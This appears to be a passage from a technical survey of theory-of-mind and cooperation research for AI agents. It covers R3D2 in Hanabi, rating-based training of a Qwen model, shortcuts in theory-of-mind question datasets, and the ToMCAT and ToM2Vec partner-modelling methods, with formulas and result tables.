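Earlier Hanabi agents received the state of the game as a string of bits and chose from a fixed list of numbered actions. Both depend on the number of players, so an agent trained on two-player games could not play in a three-player game. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* introduced R3D2, which avoids this problem by reading a description of the game in words. The description lists the remaining lives and hint tokens, the stacks, the other players' hands and what each player has learned from hints. Adding a player only makes the description longer. Actions are also short phrases, such as "reveal blue 2", which means telling player 2 which of their cards are blue.

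R3D2 has one network for the description and another for the action. Each begins with two layers of TinyBERT, a small pretrained language model. The design comes from an earlier network for text games, which computes the value of action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$Q(s, a) = f(s)^{\top} g(a)$$

Here $f$ and $g$ turn the two texts into vectors of the same length. If $f(s)$ is $(1, 2)$, an action with the vector $(0.5, 0.5)$ has a value of 1.5, and one with the vector $(1, 0)$ has a value of 1. R3D2 adds a recurrent layer to each network so that it can use information from earlier turns, and it combines the two vectors in a slightly more elaborate way. It can evaluate any number of actions as long as each has a description, but it has to process each legal action separately.

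R3D2 learns through self-play using R2D2, an earlier recurrent Q-learning algorithm that also underlies the Other-Play and off-belief agents it was compared with. One version learned the game with a fixed number of players, while another learned games of two to five players at the same time, with the same total amount of training.

R3D2 averages at least 20 points in self-play with two to four players and about 18 with five, according to *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*. The best two-player specialists average about 24. But in two-player games, R3D2 agents from separate training runs scored about as well with each other as with copies of themselves, which *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* describes as a first for agents trained through self-play. With more players, cross-play scores fell further below self-play scores. R3D2 also did better with off-belief agents than ordinary self-play and Other-Play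 agents did. The version trained on all four team sizes cooperated best with agents trained by other methods. These comparisons used only three training runs per method.

An intermediate agent, which read the same text as R3D2 but chose from a numbered list of actions, consistently scored lower in cross-play, so reading the game as text is not enough to produce R3D2's result. In a numbered list, "reveal red" and "reveal blue" are unrelated options, and a network can easily learn to use them for different purposes. As phrases, they share most of their words, which may lead the network to treat them alike and make arbitrary colour codes less likely. This would have much the same effect as shuffling the colours in Other-Play, making R3D2 more compatible with unfamiliar partners without giving it a better understanding of any particular one.

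The same research allows a rough comparison between imitation and self-play. Two small language models, BERT and DistilBERT, averaged about 10 points after the researchers trained them to predict good moves. Using more than about three quarters of the dataset didn't help further. R3D2, which contains an even smaller relative of BERT, learned through self-play and scored at least twice as much in two-player games. Interaction may not explain the whole difference, because R3D2 also has a recurrent memory and other components that the imitating models lacked.

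### Learning from ratings of Hanabi moves

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, by contrast, added game experience to a language model. While language models played Hanabi for the benchmark, they also rated every legal move from −1 to 1. The researchers published these ratings for 560 games as the HanabiRewards dataset. They used the ratings from OpenAI's o3 to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters.

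In each of about 6,000 recorded positions, the model wrote 16 answers, each ending in a move. The reward $r_i$ for answer $i$ was o3's rating of the chosen move. The training algorithm, a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers. The algorithm rescales these differences, then makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If there were only four answers, with rewards of 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8, their values of $A_i$ would be 1.03, 0.10, 0.10 and −1.23. The model would learn mainly to choose the first move more often and the last one less often.

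Training raised the model's average score from 4.8 points to 12.3 (156%) with the Sherlock prompt, which lists what each card could still be. With the Mycroft prompt, which has the model track the game in its own notes, the average rose from 1.7 to 8.3. The trained model scored higher than GPT-4.1, the best non-reasoning model in the study, and about 3 points lower than the reasoning model o4-mini. Training a copy of the model to imitate the games of o3 and Grok-3-mini had raised its score by only about 21%.

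The researchers also compared the language model with agents that learned by playing. They trained a separate agent for each number of players with MAPPO, a standard multi-agent reinforcement-learning method. Over 64,000 games each, the agents' best average for any 6,400-game stretch was 6.4 points. The language model's training positions came from only 160 games. The comparison shows how much a pretrained model and a capable judge can contribute, but it doesn't show that learning from ratings is generally better than learning from play, because successful Hanabi agents have usually needed tens of millions of games.

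The training also differs from self-play because no partner responded to the model's moves while it was learning. The model chose a move in a recorded position, received o3's rating, and moved on to another position. If o3 rates a subtle hint too low, the model learns to avoid it, even if a partner would have understood. o3 also couldn't see its own cards when it rated the moves. The researchers suggest using a judge that can see them and continuing the model's training with online self-play.

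### Understanding a partner or following the game

One pair of transcripts suggests that training can correct a failure to take the partner's perspective. On the first turn of a game, the partner held two 1s, either of which was safe to play. The untrained Qwen model considered hinting about them but assumed that the partner already knew its own cards, so it hinted about 3s instead. Models made the same kind of mistake in Decrypto when they assumed that an eavesdropper shared their knowledge. After imitation training, the model reasoned that its partner lacked the information to identify a playable card and hinted about 1s, and the partner then played one.

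But the model could have learned to open with this hint simply because good players often do. Its explanation was that the hint would identify exactly one card, but the hint identified two. The transcript also comes from the model that learned by imitation, so it doesn't show the effect of training with the ratings.

To look for effects beyond Hanabi, the researchers had the model trained on ratings play a group-guessing game. Ten copies of a model each propose a number, and the sum has to match a hidden target within 50 rounds. The copies aren't told how many players there are or what the others guessed, only whether the sum was too high or too low. The share of games won rose from 61.0% to 73.0% in one set of 200 games and from 60.5% to 71.5% in another. Across both sets, the difference is about three and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

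To do well in this game, a player has to allow for the others' reactions. If the sum is 20 too low and all ten players raise their guesses by 20, the new sum is 180 too high. A player could avoid this by reasoning about what the others will do, or by learning to make small adjustments after any feedback. The win rate alone doesn't show which of these a player is doing.

Other results suggest that the model learned more general skills. On EventQA, which doesn't require a partner and tests whether a model can keep track of events in long texts, accuracy rose by 1.6 points for the shortest texts and 6.4 points for the longest. The model also became slightly better at following instructions, while its results on a mathematics test stayed nearly the same.

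Hanabi training may have taught the model both to track a changing situation and to consider what its partner knows. To help separate the two, the researchers could train another copy of Qwen on a solitary card game that requires just as much tracking, with ratings from the same judge. If this copy improved as much on group guessing, partner modelling would probably not explain the Hanabi model's improvement. Pairing the Hanabi model with unfamiliar partners would also show whether it had learned to interpret their moves or only to choose moves that o3 rates highly.

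### Reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind questions

A more direct way to teach a language model about beliefs and intentions is to reward it for correctly answering questions about them, though how well this works depends on the questions. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that simple rules could answer many of the questions in four of eight popular datasets. They asked a language model to propose such rules after reading a small sample, then tested the rules on other questions. They flagged a dataset if a rule beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points, or if superficial features such as the length of an option predicted the answer too well.

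The clearest case was Hi-ToM, a dataset of stories about nested beliefs. One question might be where Nathan thinks that Emma thinks that Jack thinks the beans are. The shortcut is to find where the beans were when Nathan left the room and ignore Emma and Jack. This rule gave the right answer to 95% of all questions and 99% of those with three or four levels of belief. Aru and colleagues had raised a similar concern about gridworld tests, but here the researchers wrote down the shortcut and measured how well it worked.

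High scores after training on such data can be misleading. After training on ExploreToM, another dataset with shortcuts, a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters improved from 62% to between 94% and 96% on new questions of the same kind, but its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 44% to about 35%. The drop is hard to interpret because Hi-ToM has a shortcut too, and the model may have learned a rule that worked on ExploreToM but not on Hi-ToM. Whatever caused the drop, the high score on ExploreToM did not reflect a general ability to reason about beliefs.

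Zhong and colleagues then compared training methods on four datasets in which they had found no shortcuts. OpenToM consists of stories and ToMATO of conversations, while MMToM and MuMA-ToM combine text with visual scenes. Supervised training taught the model to give the correct answer directly, while reinforcement training had it write out its reasoning first and rewarded it for a correct answer in the right format. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the 7-billion-parameter models.

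| Training | OpenToM | ToMATO | MMToM | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 67.5 | 45.0 | 43.3 |
| Supervised | 83.1 | 87.9 | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| Reinforcement, with reasoning | 89.1 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 81.1 |

Either method produced most of the improvement over the untrained model, but reinforcement training did better on harder questions. On OpenToM, the two methods were equally accurate on questions about what one character believes. On questions about what one character thinks another believes, reinforcement training scored 87.7% and supervised training 77.3%. When the models had trained only on the simpler questions, they scored 74.3% on the harder ones with reinforcement training and 65.3% with supervised training.

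The model trained with reinforcement learning also lost less accuracy on OpenToM when a small change to a story, such as replacing "like" with "dislike", reversed the correct answer. Its accuracy fell by 7.9 points, compared with 17.1 for the supervised model. A model that relied mainly on the usual pattern of a story would lose more accuracy than one that tracked what the characters wanted.

These results don't show that reinforcement learning alone is better. A version that learned from rewards but answered without written reasoning scored 78.7% on OpenToM, below the supervised model. The supervised model wasn't trained to write out its reasoning, so the main comparison changes both the training method and the use of written reasoning. Training a supervised model on good examples of reasoning would help separate their effects.

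### Why answering questions is different from interacting

Question answering and interaction can both use reinforcement learning, but the model's actions have different consequences. With a fixed set of questions, training maximises

$$J_{\text{questions}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[r(x, \pi(x))\right]$$

Here $x$ is a question from the dataset $D$, $\pi(x)$ is the model's answer and $r$ is the reward. Nothing the model does changes which questions it will face. When it plays with a partner, training maximises

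$$J_{\text{play}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi,\, \pi^{\text{partner}})}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is everything that happens in the game and $R$ is the total reward. The model's policy helps to determine $\tau$, because each move affects what the partner knows and does next.

For example, a model can earn a reward on a false-belief question by answering that Sally will look in her basket. If it were playing a game with Sally in which they both needed the toy, it would have to realise without being asked that she doesn't know the toy has moved. It would also have to decide whether to tell her, fetch the toy itself or let her look, and Sally's reaction would affect whether its choice worked.

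By this definition, training on Hanabi ratings counts as training on questions. The positions came from a real game, but they were fixed in advance, so the model's choices never led to new ones. R3D2, by contrast, learned from games in which its own moves led to new positions.

### ToMnet inside a cooking team

Among the newer systems, *ToMCAT* reuses an observer network most directly. Its observer keeps ToMnet's three modules but belongs to an agent that takes part in the task. The observer's input is therefore limited to what its agent observes, plus the agent's own profile, a list of how much the agent values events such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. The observer needs this profile because teammates behave differently depending on whom they work with.

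The observer learns about a teammate from the first 100 steps of each of four earlier 200-step episodes and the latest 10 steps of the current one. It predicts the teammate's next action, some features of the teammate's later behaviour, and whether the teammate likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each kind of event. The character and mental state nets each summarise their input in eight numbers.

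These summaries then guide a planner. The planner is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a plausible sequence of future observations for both agents. At each step, it estimates how much of the current draft $\tau$ is noise, once without any extra information and once with the summaries and the agent's profile, $y$. It combines the two estimates:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(\tau) + \omega\left[\epsilon(\tau, y) - \epsilon(\tau)\right]$$

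The difference in brackets is the effect of knowing $y$, and $\omega$ sets how strongly this affects the plan. Another network predicts the actions that would produce the planned observations. The agent follows its plan until the plan ends or events differ too much from what it expected, then replans. This worked about as well as replanning at every step, with about a third as many plans.

The researchers tested the system in a version of the Overcooked kitchen. They designed seven profiles, including a cook, a server and a follower that only tries to stay near its teammate, and trained a pair of agents for every combination of two different profiles. They then trained the observer and the planner on recordings of these 21 teams. In the tests, a ToMCAT agent replaced one member of a team for 500 episodes. Each soup was worth 20 points.

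| What guides the planner | Team reward with past episodes of the teammate | Team reward without them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| A high team reward | 11.4 | 10.9 |
| The agent's own profile | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| The agent's profile and the observer's summaries | 23.5 | 12.5 |

When past episodes of the teammate were available, adding the observer's summaries of them raised the agent's reward from 14.2 to 23.5. The planner was otherwise the same, so this is good evidence that information about a teammate can improve an agent's actions as well as its predictions. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ToMnet's design, because the planner without the summaries had no access to the past episodes. Two agents that had trained together scored 42.0, so the summaries closed only part of the gap.

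The advantage disappeared when the agent had to learn about its teammate during the episode. The observer still learned a good deal about the teammate, assigning an average probability of up to 0.89 to its true profile. But the planner was trained only with summaries based on the first halves of four past episodes, and it did not perform well with less informative ones. The researchers suggest varying the number of past episodes in training, including using none, and collecting data from agents that had not trained together. The "unknown" teammates came from the same 21 teams as the training data, so a new kind of teammate might be even harder to work with.

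In a further test, high reward in self-play again did not carry over to play with a different kind of teammate. Two ToMCAT agents whose planners aimed only for a high team reward earned 34.6 together, more than with any other kind of guidance. The same approach earned about 11 with a teammate that didn't use the same planner.

### Predicting a partner's unwritten thoughts

In *ToM2VEC*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) train a language model to predict what its partner is thinking. The method resembles ToMnet's training on the agents' own belief estimates. Rabinowitz and colleagues doubted that such training would scale, because these estimates are rarely available outside a simulation. But language models can write out their reasoning, and researchers can record the internal activity that goes with it.

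During training, two copies of Qwen3-8B play together. The partner reasons about its next move, and the program records its internal state at ten points, from the beginning of the reasoning to the end. Each state is a vector, $z_k$. The other copy sees only its own side of the game and has to produce ten similar vectors, $\hat z_k$, before it starts its own reasoning. It produces them one at a time, feeding each back in as the next input instead of converting it into a word. The loss is

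$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ToM}} = 1 - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \cos(\hat z_k, z_k)$$

This is zero when every predicted vector points in the same direction as the recorded one. Training does not use the game score. After training, the agent no longer sees its partner's reasoning. It produces its ten vectors, which influence what it writes and does next.

The researchers use vectors because a written prediction tends to commit the agent to one idea of what its partner will do. If a chef might fetch either an onion or a dish, a vector may be able to represent both possibilities. To test this, they trained one comparison agent to summarize its partner's reasoning in words. They gave another the partner's actual next action and intention to measure how much perfect information would help. The table shows average scores in three Overcooked kitchens.

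| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 94.7 |
| With a prompt to consider the partner | 96.4 |
| Trained to describe the partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 |
| ToM2Vec | 106.7 |
| Given the partner's actual plans | 117.7 |

ToM2Vec achieved about half the improvement possible with perfect information. It also helped with partners it had never trained with. When the partner was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, the average rose from 167 with the untrained agent to 185, and with Google's Gemma-4 it rose from 81 to 89.

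ToM2Vec's advantage over written predictions was smaller in some other games. In negotiations among several parties, the untrained model reached a deal 62% of the time, the agent that predicted in words 64% and ToM2Vec 71%. In Hanabi, the untrained model averaged 8.9 points, the agent that predicted in words 10.6 and ToM2Vec 11.3, so written predictions provided most of the benefit. In Decrypto, the untrained model won 10.4% of games as the player who interprets the hints, the agent that predicted in words 13.6% and ToM2Vec 14.8%. The difference between the last two is small enough to be due to chance.

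Sivakumaran and colleagues also asked the agents about their partners in Overcooked. Each question had six possible answers, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. They got the correct answers by questioning the partner model and observing its next action.

| Question | Untrained | Trained to predict in words | ToM2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the partner think you are trying to do? | 41.7% | 46.7% | 52.3% |
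| What is the partner trying to do? | 53.0% | 59.3% | 62.3% |
| What will the partner do next? | 55.3% | 61.3% | 64.0% |

These answers support the claim that the training improved the agent's model of its partner, and the first question concerns a nested belief. The researchers also extracted vectors from the partner's real situation and from altered ones, such as a different kitchen. The partner's true reasoning was easiest to predict from the vectors for the real situation in 98.6% of cases, which shows that the vectors contain specific information about that reasoning. However, these particular vectors came from the partner's side of the game, so the result does not show how much of that information the agent can infer from its own side.

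Training an agent to predict its own next thoughts in the same way would also be useful. If its scores rose as much, the benefit would come from the extra internal computation or a better understanding of the game rather than from modelling the partner.

The training partner is a copy of the agent, which makes the method similar to Self Other-Modeling, where an agent uses its own policy to infer another agent's goal. Both players need the same underlying model during training so that their vectors are comparable. The results with GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4 suggest that what the agent learns also applies to other language models. People may differ more from Qwen than those models do, and they don't leave a record of their thoughts at each step for an agent to learn to match.
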